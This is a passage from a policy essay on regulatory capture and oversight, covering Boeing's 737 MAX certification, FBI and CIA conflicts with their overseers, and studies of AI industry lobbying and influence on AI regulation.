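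Industry also helped to shape the delegation system. A Boeing employee who worked on the company's delegation programme co-chaired the committee whose 2012 recommendations led the FAA to expand delegation. Congress had told the FAA to work with industry on certification, so if the public interest is defined as what the legislature enacted, Boeing's role on the committee doesn't prove capture. In February 2017, a month before the agency certified the MAX, the unions representing FAA engineers and inspectors objected to further changes. They warned that a plan to cut engineers' involvement in certification oversight by 60 percent assumed that a company with large sums at stake would always judge itself correctly.

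Boeing had evidence that this assumption was unsafe. In an internal survey in November 2016, 39 percent of the representatives who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained the results from a whistleblower. Teal and the MAX's programme manager knew of the survey, but told investigators they did not regard pressure as a significant problem. The survey shows that many of the people meant to act for the FAA did not feel fully free to do so, though it does not show that anyone approved a dangerous design because of pressure.

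Concealment best explains how MCAS got through certification. Delegation made concealment easy, because the people who knew about the problem worked for Boeing and had no clear duty to tell anyone else.

### Reform and the door plug

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including how any system that acts on the flight controls without a pilot's command can fail. Under this requirement, Boeing could no longer say that it had no duty to describe MCAS. The Act also requires the FAA to approve the people a company selects as its representatives, and allows it to penalise managers who interfere with them.

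The pressure on representatives was harder to remove. In the same month, the Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions to an MCAS failure, while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. A year later, whistleblowers told the committee of continuing problems, and the FAA was still investigating undue pressure. HSToday reported that Boeing had meanwhile agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle two cases that included allegations of such pressure. This is less than one percent of what simulator training could have cost Boeing under the Southwest contract.

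An expert panel required by the Act reported in February 2024, in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. According to The Air Current, the panel credited Boeing with reorganising the management of its representatives in a way that reduced opportunities for interference, though employees doubted that the company's safety initiatives would last. The FAA's *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) accepted all 53 recommendations, 44 of which were for Boeing alone.

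Boeing had another failure on 5 January 2024, when a door plug, a panel that fills an unused door opening, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 at about 16,000 feet. Nobody died. Investigators found that Boeing workers had removed the plug during a repair and put it back without the four bolts that hold it in place. Boeing had no record of the removal.

The FAA's own inspectors had cleared the Alaska aircraft, because in 2019 the agency had taken back responsibility for issuing an airworthiness certificate for each new MAX. Delegated certification was therefore not to blame. The inspectors could not notice a missing step that nobody had written down. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) concluded that the FAA's processes for finding and resolving production problems were ineffective, and that the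 agency still struggled to deal with allegations of undue pressure.

In late September 2025 the FAA began letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks. The FAA argued that this would free its inspectors to watch the production line, which makes some sense after a failure that a final inspection missed. But the same month it proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, partly because an employee had pressed a representative to approve a 737 that the representative thought did not meet the standards. Boeing had kept its broader authority to check its own designs throughout, and the FAA renewed it for three years from June 2025.

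### Amodei's proposal for frontier models

Anthropic's Dario Amodei chose the FAA as a model for AI regulation in June 2026. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, argues that laws requiring developers to disclose their safety tests were enough while the risks were vague, but that binding rules are now necessary. He compares frontier models, the most capable AI models of their time, to cars, aircraft and drugs. His proposal has five parts:

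- A qualified third party would have to test every model above a set threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could accelerate the other three.
- The government could block or deter the release of a model with unacceptable risks in those areas, with safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.
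- The tester could be a government agency or one of several private organisations that the government authorises and inspects.
- Developers would have to protect their models from theft, test their own defences and work with the government against major attackers.
- Developers would have to report safety incidents in the four areas promptly.

Outside testers would remove the most obvious weakness of the FAA's system, which is that the manufacturer employs the inspectors. The threshold would also help, because a developer could not escape testing just by describing a new model as a small extension of an old one, as Boeing did with MCAS. However, the essay never mentions delegation or the MAX, and it leaves open who would choose and pay a private tester. Licensed verifiers could depend on developers for their income, and a standards body funded by the industry could face a similar problem.

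The difference in expertise would also remain. The FAA turned to Boeing's engineers because they understood the aircraft, and an AI developer's staff know their model far better than a visitor does. Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the information they need. A tester who depends on the developer to explain the model could end up much like the FAA engineers who learned about MCAS from Boeing's briefings.

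Safety reviews could also miss changes made after they begin. Boeing made MCAS more powerful after the FAA had begun its review, and the key reviewers never reassessed it. AI developers also keep changing their models, for instance by training them further or connecting them to new tools. The essay's five terms do not specify which changes would require a new test, although Anthropic published a separate legislative proposal with the essay. Aviation hasn't fully solved this problem either. The DOT Office of Inspector General recommended updating the rule on adding new technology to existing aircraft designs, and it still lists that recommendation as open.

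Limiting the government's power to four risks would make that power harder to abuse, but a model could pass all four tests and still be dangerous in some other way. Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the MAX, too, complied with the regulations. Amodei warns, based on Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy, that minor requirements on a fixed checklist can take up 95 percent of the effort while some of the biggest dangers are missing from the list.

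Fortune (2026) reports that in August Amodei responded to the argument that AI regulation leads to regulatory capture by saying that the debate presented a false choice. The MAX case offers little evidence on whether the rules Anthropic proposes would serve Anthropic, because Boeing wanted lighter checks on itself, whereas Anthropic is asking for heavier checks on every leading developer.

The MAX case is more relevant to what a developer would have to reveal before anything goes wrong. Amodei's terms require prompt reports of incidents, but a worrying result in a company's own laboratory may not count as one, just as Boeing's ten-second simulator test did not. The disclosure laws that Anthropic has supported would partly address this, since Amodei says their purpose is to make developers reveal the tests they run. A regulator would still need to see the results that a developer considers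 unimportant, including those it has good commercial reasons to dismiss.

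## Intelligence agencies and the committees that oversee them

Boeing kept the FAA from understanding MCAS by leaving out information. An intelligence agency seldom needs to do that, because the law lets it keep most of its work secret, and its overseers learn about that work mainly from the agency itself. The agency may also hold damaging information about its overseers. Both problems give the agency informational power, but neither is regulatory capture as Carpenter and Moss define it, because no industry is steering the oversight.

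### Hoover's files

J. Edgar Hoover ran the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) from 1924 until his death in 1972. According to the Office of Justice Programs' abstract of a book by Athan Theoharis and John Stuart Cox, he secretly started an "Obscene File" in the FBI's laboratory in 1925. He kept two more files in his own office, separate from the bureau's central records, with sexual and other damaging information about dissidents and public figures, including presidents and first ladies. His aides also wrote "summary memoranda" on the supposed subversion and immoral conduct of members of Congress.

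One of the office collections survives. Gale's *Official and Confidential Files of FBI Director J. Edgar Hoover* reproduces 164 files, most of them derogatory, on people such as John F. Kennedy and Martin Luther King Jr. According to Marquette University's *FBI (Federal Bureau of Investigation) Records*, Hoover claimed that he kept the collection himself so that nobody could read it without his permission. This let him decide who learned what was in the files, though a careful official might also lock up gossip to restrict who could read it.

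Many people believe these files kept Hoover in his job. The journalist Ronald Kessler told The Washington Times (2017) that Hoover did not trust his achievements alone to keep him in office, and the newspaper credits the files with keeping him there under eight presidents. The evidence is mostly the recollections of former colleagues. One of them said in The Washington Times (2022) that the FBI would tell a senator it had come across something about his daughter by chance and thought he would want to know. The colleague added, "From that time on, the senator's right in his pocket." Lawrence Heim, formerly of the FBI's Crime Records Division, confirmed that agents made such visits.

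A visit of this kind involves no demand, so a document proving blackmail may never have existed. Time called the released summaries, which had the names removed, "pretty tame reading". It also found evidence that Hoover had shown restraint. He had opposed the Huston plan, a Nixon White House scheme for burglaries and surveillance, and had resisted pressure to investigate Wendell Willkie, the Republican presidential candidate in 1940.

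No one can clear Hoover from the surviving files either, because they are incomplete. History Collection's *Myths and Mysteries from J. Edgar Hoover's Personal Files* recounts that after his death, his staff sorted a separate set of personal files, then shredded and burned them. Meanwhile, his successor was telling the press that no secret files existed.

There is good evidence that the FBI collected damaging material on politicians, and fair evidence that it let some of them know. It is much harder to show that any senator changed a vote, or any president kept Hoover on, because of a particular file. Presidents also had other reasons to keep him, since he was popular and they found his reports useful. A politician who feared his file would have behaved the same way if it had been empty, so the FBI's reputation for keeping files was itself a source of power, and the effect of any particular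 file is very hard to test.

### The campaign against Martin Luther King

In 1962 the FBI opened an investigation of Martin Luther King's organisation, the Southern Christian Leadership Conference, because it suspected two of his associates of being Communists who were advising him, according to the National Archives' *JFK Assassination Records*. The FBI never substantiated its charges, as The New York Review of Books points out, and the organisation had an explicit policy against employing Communists.

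Officials acted on the accusation anyway. The Justice Department, which was supposed to supervise the FBI but relied on it for the facts, warned King about his associates, and in October 1963 Attorney General Robert Kennedy approved wiretaps on him. From that December until King's death in 1968, the FBI ran what a Senate committee, quoted by The Archive, later called an "intensive campaign" against him. Agents hid microphones in his hotel rooms and offered the recordings to journalists and public figures. In November 1964 the FBI mailed him a tape with an anonymous letter, which he and his advisers understood as a threat to release the recordings unless he killed himself.

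This is a proven attempt to use secret information as leverage, and it failed, because King carried on. The FBI had far more success with the unsupported claim about communists, which it gave to people who could not check it.

The Church Committee, a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church, investigated the intelligence agencies in 1975 and 1976. It concluded in *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) that officials had used covert action to disrupt lawful politics and discredit the people involved. Martin Luther King Jr. was one of many targets. Under a set of programmes called COINTELPRO, the FBI contacted activists' employers and sent derogatory information to their families and friends. AARC's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans*, an archive's guide to the volume, also lists illegal bugging, mail opening, burglaries and the targeting of people for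 tax investigations. It also covers Operation CHAOS, in which the CIA spied inside the United States in breach of its charter.

Congress could have looked into much of this earlier. Senator Patrick Leahy, whose first vote was for the Church Committee, later recalled John Stennis, the chairman of the Armed Services Committee, berating Church for proposing it. Stennis said he could find out whatever he wanted, but didn't really want to know everything.

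### Four safeguards

The Senate set up a permanent intelligence committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977. Their members, and staff with security clearances, can read secret material that other legislators never see. This access helps only if the agency tells them what exists and if, unlike Stennis, they want to know. They also have to keep most of what they learn from the voters, so a committee that discovers an abuse may be unable to publicize it, even when that would be its most effective response.

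In 1978 Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, whose judges decide in secret whether the government may conduct certain kinds of surveillance. The judges usually hear only the government's side, so they depend on honest applications. In 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general found at least seventeen significant errors or omissions in the FBI's applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. The court can now appoint an outside adviser to argue against the government. *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, describes a case in which an adviser warned that checks on people entering the country could expose Americans' identities, and the court responded by limiting what the National Security Agency could pass on. The post suggests that these limits may go too far.

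Inspectors general investigate the departments they work in. Congress established them across much of the government in 1978, and in 1989 it gave the CIA an inspector general appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. They have better access than any outsider, but they depend on colleagues to answer truthfully, and they can lose their jobs.

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the last of these bodies, in 2004, on the recommendation of the commission that investigated the attacks of 11 September 2001, and rebuilt it as an independent agency in 2007. Its five members, drawn from both parties, have clearances and review counterterrorism programmes, but they can only advise. In January 2014, after Edward Snowden's leaks, the board concluded that the bulk collection of Americans' telephone records had no viable legal basis. It had said nothing in public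 about the programme before the leaks, which suggests that a small, part-time board depends heavily on others to alert it to problems.

### The Senate's inquiry into CIA interrogation

The CIA's detention and interrogation programme, which began in 2002, was the hardest test of the committees. As chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, Feinstein (2014) told the Senate in *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report* that for four years the CIA had briefed only the committee's chairman and vice chairman. The other members learned of the programme in September 2006, a few hours before President Bush announced it publicly.

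In December 2007 members of the Senate Intelligence Committee learned from the *New York Times* that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of some early interrogations. Michael Hayden, the CIA's director, said that written cables described the sessions more than adequately, and let the committee's staff read them. Two staff members spent many months of nights and weekends reading the cables. They found treatment far harsher than the CIA had described, and in March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 for a full investigation.

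The committee wanted complete documents, including the names of officers and the locations of secret prisons, delivered to its own offices, and it threatened a subpoena to get them. Leon Panetta, Hayden's successor, agreed to provide complete documents, but only on computers in a CIA building in northern Virginia. The senators asked for a separate network drive that no one from the CIA except its technicians could enter. Panetta replied that his staff would also need access for other tasks, such as loading documents, and nobody signed a final agreement. In exchange for unusually full access, the committee let the CIA own and run the system on which it worked.

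This gave the CIA several ways to slow or shape the inquiry. It hired contractors to read all 6.2 million pages, more than once, before the committee could see them, and it delivered the pages without an index. In 2010 the committee's staff noticed that documents they had already received were disappearing. About 920 documents or pages disappeared in total. According to Feinstein, the CIA first denied removing anything, then blamed its contractors, then said the White House had ordered the removal, which the White House denied. The CIA apologised and promised not to do it again.

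An internal CIA board later gave the agency's explanation in its *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2014). According to the board, staff had released 926 documents by mistake, before anyone had checked whether the president might claim a legal privilege to withhold them. The White House then reviewed the documents, and most went back. This explanation is plausible, but the committee could hardly have checked it because the evidence had been on the CIA's computers.

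### The search of the committee's computers

In 2010, the committee's staff used the CIA's search tool and found drafts of what is now known as the Panetta review, an internal CIA summary of the same documents. Most of these drafts later disappeared from the system as well. The committee approved its 6,300-page study in December 2012, and the following June the CIA formally disputed important parts of it. Feinstein said that the Panetta review had acknowledged some of the facts the CIA was now disputing.

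The staff printed part of the review, blacked out the most sensitive names themselves, and took it to a safe in the Senate. This broke the 2009 arrangement, which required the CIA to examine documents before they left the building. Feinstein argued that her staff had made the same deletions the CIA would have made, and that they had to protect the document because the CIA had already destroyed tapes and removed files.

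When Feinstein asked for the complete review, the CIA refused. In January 2014 CIA officials began to suspect that the committee already had a copy. Two CIA lawyers had three technicians look for it on the committee's drive three times between 9 and 12 January. The lawyers also asked a monitoring team to examine the committee staff's activity, and told the team that the CIA's director, John Brennan, had ordered this. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014) found no evidence that Brennan had ordered the examination or knew about it.

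Brennan ordered a halt on 14 January and told Feinstein about the search the next day. He proposed a joint forensic review, which she declined. The CIA's Office of Security still went ahead on its own. It searched the emails of the committee's majority staff by keyword and read some of them.

In February the CIA's acting general counsel reported the Senate staff to the Justice Department for possible hacking. He had been the chief lawyer of the unit that ran the interrogation programme, and his name appears more than 1,600 times in the committee's study. Feinstein called his report a potential effort to intimidate her staff. She made the dispute public in the Senate on 11 March. The same day Brennan denied that the CIA had hacked into Senate computers and called the idea "beyond the scope of reason", according to VICE News' *The CIA Just Admitted That It Spied on the US Senate*.

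The inspector general, David Buckley, largely vindicated Feinstein. In the CIA Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Report* (2014), published on 31 July, he found that five employees had improperly accessed the committee's drives or caused others to, and that the three technicians had shown "a lack of candor" in interviews. The accusation against the Senate staff rested on inaccurate information. The Justice Department declined to open a criminal case against either side. Brennan apologised to Feinstein and other committee leaders. He also appointed a board under former senator Evan Bayh to consider discipline, according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA apologizes, admits it improperly searched Senate computers* (2014).

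Bayh's board judged the CIA much less harshly and recommended no punishment. It pointed out that the network belonged to the CIA and held some of its most sensitive secrets, that every user clicked through a warning not to expect privacy, and that earlier searches of the committee's side had been "commonplace". The committee itself had requested some of those searches. These are fair points about checking whether a document is in a database, but they don't excuse reading the emails of people investigating the agency. The board itself accepted that both sides understood the committee's work to be protected. The CIA had called that work "the property of the Committee" in a court filing quoted in the *Wyden Statement on CIA Search of Computers Used by Senate Intelligence Committee* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden, 2014).

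Buckley did not investigate the Senate's staff, so his findings don't establish whether they had broken any rules. But as the CIA's inspector general, he established facts that the agency's overseers in the Senate could not. Feinstein had sent Brennan twelve questions in January and had received no answers by March, whereas Buckley could interview the technicians again when their first answers left things out.

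### Who edits the published version

In April 2014 the committee voted to release a summary of several hundred pages, and the White House gave the CIA the main role in proposing redactions, so the agency was editing a report about itself. In August Feinstein postponed the release, objecting that the proposed redactions removed facts that supported the committee's conclusions. Unredacted's *CIA IG Report Shows Agency Spied on Senate Staff After All* (2014) covered the delay alongside the inspector general's findings.

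Much of the argument was about pseudonyms. The committee had already replaced officers' names with invented ones, but the CIA wanted these blacked out too, in case readers used them to identify the officers. That risk was real, but without pseudonyms a reader can't tell whether the same officer appears in one episode or in twenty. The CIA mostly got its way. The summary came out on 9 December 2014, and the full study is still classified. AI companies and their outside evaluators now also have to settle who may remove what from a report.

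The committee eventually succeeded, though it took more than five years and about $40 million. It had a large majority for starting the inquiry, a president who supported publication, and a chairman willing to attack the CIA in public. If any one of these had been missing, the CIA's control of the documents might have stopped the committee.

### The inspectors general and the privacy board since 2025

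On 24 January 2025, four days into his second term, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general in a two-sentence email that cited "changing priorities". By law, a president can remove inspectors general but must give Congress thirty days' notice and a specific reason for each dismissal. Eight of those dismissed sued, including the inspector general of the Defense Department.

Judge Ana Reyes ruled in September 2025 that Trump had almost certainly broken the law by dismissing the inspectors general, but she did not reinstate them. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth* explains her reasoning that they had not suffered irreparable harm, because he could give notice and dismiss them again a month later. This makes sense for the inspectors, but the notice period exists largely for the benefit of Congress, which gets a month to ask what an inspector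 was working on, and Congress was not the plaintiff. The case resumed in July 2026, with the inspectors still out of their jobs. America First Legal, a conservative group, argues in a brief supporting the administration that presidents can remove appointed officials at will and that reinstating the inspectors would make the executive branch less accountable.

In the same week, on 21 January, the White House told two members of the privacy board, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, to resign within two days, and dismissed them when they refused. Another member, Beth Williams, stayed, but the board no longer had a quorum. LeBlanc and Felten alleged in court that the sole purpose of the dismissals was to deprive the board of a quorum, and that this would "starve Congress of the information it needs".

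The board's staff kept working after the dismissals, and in April 2026, when Congress was about to vote on renewing Section 702, they published a long report on it. The law lets the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad through American companies. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, the FBI's searches of this material for information about Americans had fallen from about 57,000 in 2023 to 7,400 in 2025, and 98.5 percent of them complied with the latest rules. Congress therefore still had some information, but on one disputed power the published account relies on the Justice Department's assurance that it was using the power narrowly. In 2023, when the board had all five members, a majority that included LeBlanc and Felten recommended that the surveillance court approve the FBI's access to Americans' communications, whereas a staff report includes no votes or dissents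 from members.

LeBlanc and Felten won their case in May 2025, when Judge Reggie Walton held that Congress had meant to give them removal protection, which lets the president dismiss an official only for stated causes. Six weeks later, the D.C. Circuit suspended his order in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). The appeals judges thought the government would probably win the appeal because the statute does not clearly limit the president's power to dismiss members.

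The Supreme Court then made such limits harder to defend. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026, it voted six to three to uphold Trump's dismissal of a Federal Trade Commission member and overturned a 1935 precedent, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reports. In October it refused to hear a similar case from a former member of the National Labor Relations Board. The principle covers agencies that wield significant executive power, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Won't Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal*. The privacy board issues no rules and punishes nobody, so its members may be able to argue that the ruling doesn't cover them.

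The president's power to dismiss officials is a weak safeguard against the abuse of secret information, because it works well against watchdogs but badly against the officials they watch. An official with secret files and a secure job would be a serious danger, but Hoover had no removal protection, and any of the eight presidents he served could have dismissed him. If the stories about his files are true, they were afraid to, and a stronger legal power of removal would not have helped. LeBlanc and Felten were watchdogs with no secrets to threaten anyone with, and the White House removed them with an email.

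The D.C. Circuit heard the government's appeal against Walton's ruling on 17 November 2026. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that LeBlanc and Felten's lawyer argued that Congress showed it wanted an independent board when it moved the board out of the president's executive office and deleted a crucial clause from its statute. Even if they win, only LeBlanc could return, for a term that ends in January 2028. Felten's right to stay on ran out in January 2026, while the courts were waiting for the decision in *Slaughter*.

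## Three studies of industry influence on AI rules

People who investigated the Atomic Energy Commission, Boeing and the CIA eventually read internal memos, minutes and cables. Few such records have come out of AI companies, so researchers who study the industry's influence on the rules that govern it have used other evidence. One team interviewed policy experts, another coded news articles, and a third analysed written comments to US agencies. Their findings seem to conflict. The experts and the news articles described companies trying to influence policy in many ways, but in the written comments companies offered less evidence than almost anyone else.

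### What policy experts described

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) gave an early account of how AI companies might capture US policy. They held 17 anonymous interviews in January and February 2024 with current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at American and European think tanks and advocacy groups. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible routes of influence and asked which ones mattered most in AI policy.

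Agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions officials consider, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. For example, companies were telling officials that regulation would make the United States lose an arms race with China, and were publishing voluntary safety policies that could become the starting point for legislation. Thirteen interviews covered advocacy, including private meetings and dinners, and ten covered industry's influence on academic research. Nine covered "information management", in which a company withholds what it knows about its models or releases only flattering examples. Seven covered the high status of technology executives, and seven covered industry's influence over the media.

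Only one expert mentioned information overload, the practice Wagner described of flooding officials with material. A former congressional staffer described a subtler tactic, saying that companies like to argue about technical details because they know far more about them. The staffer compared the companies to the military, which will always win an argument about its own statistics.

These numbers count the experts who noticed each route and don't measure how much it changed any rule. The sample was small and not random, it left out anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, and the table may have prompted some answers. Most of the experts did not think US policy was already captured. They mainly feared weak rules or none, and only three discussed Stigler's older worry that leading firms would use regulation against competitors. An economist among them thought this worry hardly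 applied when a single training run could cost a billion dollars.

The interviews also show why capture is hard to diagnose in AI. Carpenter and Moss's test begins with a stated public interest, but the AI policy experts did not agree on one. When asked what regulation should achieve, they named 14 different goals.

### What news reports contain

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, tried to list every method the industry uses to influence AI rules. Seven experts met weekly for more than ten months to discuss news about AI regulation, and combined their notes with research on capture, including work on tobacco, oil and drug companies. They tested a draft list on 25 articles drawn at random from 100 they had collected, then revised it. They applied the revised list to 75 Reuters articles published around the time of the negotiations on the European Union's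 AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France.

The final taxonomy has 27 mechanisms in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicts of interest, market influence, evasion of the law, and influence on knowledge and public debate. The team found 249 instances across the 100 articles. Influence on knowledge and debate was the most common category, followed by evasion of the law, which includes ignoring or misreading antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. The argument that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 percent of the articles, and complaints about red tape in 15 percent.

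Two researchers coded each article separately. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles and no mechanisms in common for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any mechanism they could not agree on. This is a reasonable way to use expert judgement, but another team could easily arrive at a different total.

Some of the mechanisms are also far from capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. A company that exaggerates what its product can do, or complains about unfair treatment, may not have changed any policy. A government that considers only the industry's position also counts as an instance, although officials may have found that position convincing on its merits.

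The study could not show how common capture is, even if its coding were perfect. That would require a sample of regulatory decisions, including those no journalist covered. The team instead picked articles about AI regulation, and filtered the Reuters headlines for words such as "antitrust" and the names of large companies. That filter probably favoured stories about companies in legal trouble. Journalists can also find out about a lawsuit much more easily than about a private conversation. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles from the experts' collection but only 3 percent of the Reuters articles, so the result depends heavily on who chooses the articles.

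Birhane and colleagues urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, though they state that they did not measure its extent or its effect on rules. They may be right that it is one, but their counts cannot establish this.

### What companies put in writing

When a US agency plans a rule or wants advice, it opens a docket, a public file to which anyone can submit comments. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues examined 40 AI-related dockets from ten agencies. They started with 13,698 comments and removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals. They also removed mass-campaign letters and supplementary attachments, which left 2,664 comments. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then used a statistical model to compare types of commenter, holding comment length constant.

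| Commenter | Sources cited, relative to a business comment of equal length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 | 1.74 to 3.32 |
| Civil society organisations | 2.32 | 1.83 to 2.95 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 1.29 to 3.59 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 1.33 to 2.08 |
| Businesses | 1.00 | (baseline) |
| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.48 to 0.79 |

A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, mostly websites. Universities cited research articles at roughly eight times the business rate. In this part of the study, 38 of the 779 commenters made more than half of all self-citations, and they included universities and civil society organisations as well as businesses and trade associations. The team had expected businesses to cite their own work more than others did, as food companies had done in public health consultations.

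Tran and colleagues conclude that there is little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. This is useful evidence, but the test is narrow. Wagner's argument was about volume, and the study compares comments at equal length, which removes differences in volume. Businesses also submitted 709 comments, more than any other group. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources at more than three times the business rate. Companies may leave the documented arguments to their associations, in which case counting the two separately makes the industry look less prepared than it is.

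Citations are also a poor measure of what a company knows. The most valuable thing an AI developer could tell a regulator is probably an unpublished test result, which has no citation. The method can't detect what a commenter left out, how a commenter used a source, whether the agency considered the comment, or what was said in private meetings, phone calls or dinners. Agencies often cite comments without acting on them. In Alexander Love's analysis of 854 federal rules, which the study discusses, about two-thirds of the agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text.

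### Why the findings are compatible

The studies covered different stages of policymaking. A European think-tank executive told Wei and colleagues that the most important stage may be the earliest, before anyone has drafted a proposal, because it fixes how people see the problem. An agency usually opens a docket later, after it has chosen its questions. A company that helped choose those questions has less need to fill its comment with evidence.

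The expert interviews and the comments are also more consistent than they first appear. Only one expert mentioned flooding, and the comments show little sign of it. Nine interviews covered selective disclosure, which would produce thinly documented comments like those that businesses submitted. But a company with nothing to hide might submit the same kind of comment because its legal department was busy, so the thin comments do not prove that anyone withheld information.

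The near-absence of lobbying from the Reuters articles is also easy to explain. Interviewees identified advocacy as important in thirteen interviews, but much of it happens in private, and a routine meeting is seldom news. The three studies' observations can therefore all be accurate. None of the studies compared actual decisions with a stated public interest and traced the difference to a company's actions, so none establishes that AI policy has been captured.

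### Lobbying and campaign money

Official filings put dollar amounts on some of the influence that the studies could not show. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) gives the companies' declared spending on federal lobbying from July to September 2026: $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. The total is $5.79 million; the $7.5 million in the headline comes from a watchdog group. Nvidia used a different accounting method from the other two companies.

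Lobbying spending has grown quickly. In the first quarter, Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Older technology companies still spend more. Apple spent $3.1 million in the third quarter, and Google regularly spends over $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records*. Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter. That is about three for every five members of Congress, though they also lobby on matters other than AI.

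OpenAI's lobbying topics included cybersecurity assessments of frontier models and oversight of AI safety, both central to what a regulator would need to know. But the filings give only the sum spent and the subject, not what the company told officials. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that these disclosures don't show whether a public decision changed or which side the company took.

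Much larger sums went into the 2026 congressional elections. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Benjamin Horowitz were among the donors who gave $125 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if it doesn't coordinate with candidates). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that an affiliated committee spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, who had backed AI regulation as a state legislator in New York. Bores lost and blamed AI "oligarchs", although one defeat isn't enough evidence to judge the money's effect.

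The AI industry funded both sides of the debate over regulation. Anthropic gave half of the $80 million raised by Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more government oversight of AI. By late October, groups that favour looser AI rules had spent about $36 million supporting or opposing candidates, and groups that favour tighter oversight had spent about $25.6 million, according to UA.News' *Independent groups spend $3.1B on US congressional elections*. In the interviews of early 2024, only four experts named donations and gifts as an important route of influence, a finding that soon became outdated.

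### Giving public-interest groups a seat

Anthropic's donation also complicates one of the best-known remedies for capture. In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed "tripartism", which adds a public-interest group, such as a trade union or an environmental organisation, to the dealings between a regulator and a firm. The group would have three rights:

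1. It could see all the information available to the regulator.
2. It would have a seat at the table when the regulator and the firm negotiate.
3. It could sue or prosecute under the regulatory statute, just as the regulator can.

Ayres and Braithwaite wanted regulators and firms to cooperate, because persuasion is usually cheaper than litigation and often works better. But cooperation depends on repeated dealings, trust and discretion, which also make capture easier. Rotating inspectors or binding them with rigid rules would reduce the risk of capture, but it would also reduce useful cooperation. Tripartism is meant to preserve cooperation while letting a public interest group monitor it. If an agency quietly agrees to overlook a violation, the group can find out from the files, object in the meeting and, if that fails, go to court, so the firm would have to win over the group as well as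 the agency.

In 1972 the Union of Concerned Scientists showed that an outside group can make good use of a regulator's own memos, though it had to threaten a lawsuit to get them. The comments on AI dockets suggest that civil society organisations would also contribute evidence. Wei and colleagues recommend giving groups outside industry more access to policymaking, especially early on, but warn that consultation can slow it down.

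A firm can also capture a watchdog group by funding it, hiring its staff or flattering its leaders. One researcher in the 2024 interviews recalled talking with a circle of people at an AI ethics conference who were all very critical of corporate influence. When the researcher asked how many had ever been affiliated with Google's DeepMind, a large share had. Public First Action gets half its money from Anthropic, so it would be an awkward choice to oversee the company, even if both sincerely want stricter rules. It isn't a tripartite watchdog, however, and nothing suggests that it has softened its views to please Anthropic.

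Ayres and Braithwaite proposed making the role contestable, so that if one group becomes too friendly with the firm, a rival can expose it and compete for its place. This is a good solution when several competent groups have separate sources of income. It is weaker in AI, where academics often depend on companies for computing power and funding, and rival groups might rely on the same few donors. Competition could also reward the group that looks toughest, and that group might block an agreement that would have made the public safer.

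Secrecy creates another difficulty. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted every member of the group to have access to the regulator's information, which is hard to accept when the files describe how a model could help someone build a weapon. If only a few cleared representatives had access, they could discover an abuse and be unable to tell the public, as can happen to members of the Senate Intelligence Committee. The group would also be limited by what information the regulator had. A passengers' group with access to the FAA's files in 2016 would have read the same incomplete documents about MCAS as the agency's engineers.

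## FINRA and the proposal for an industry-funded AI standards body

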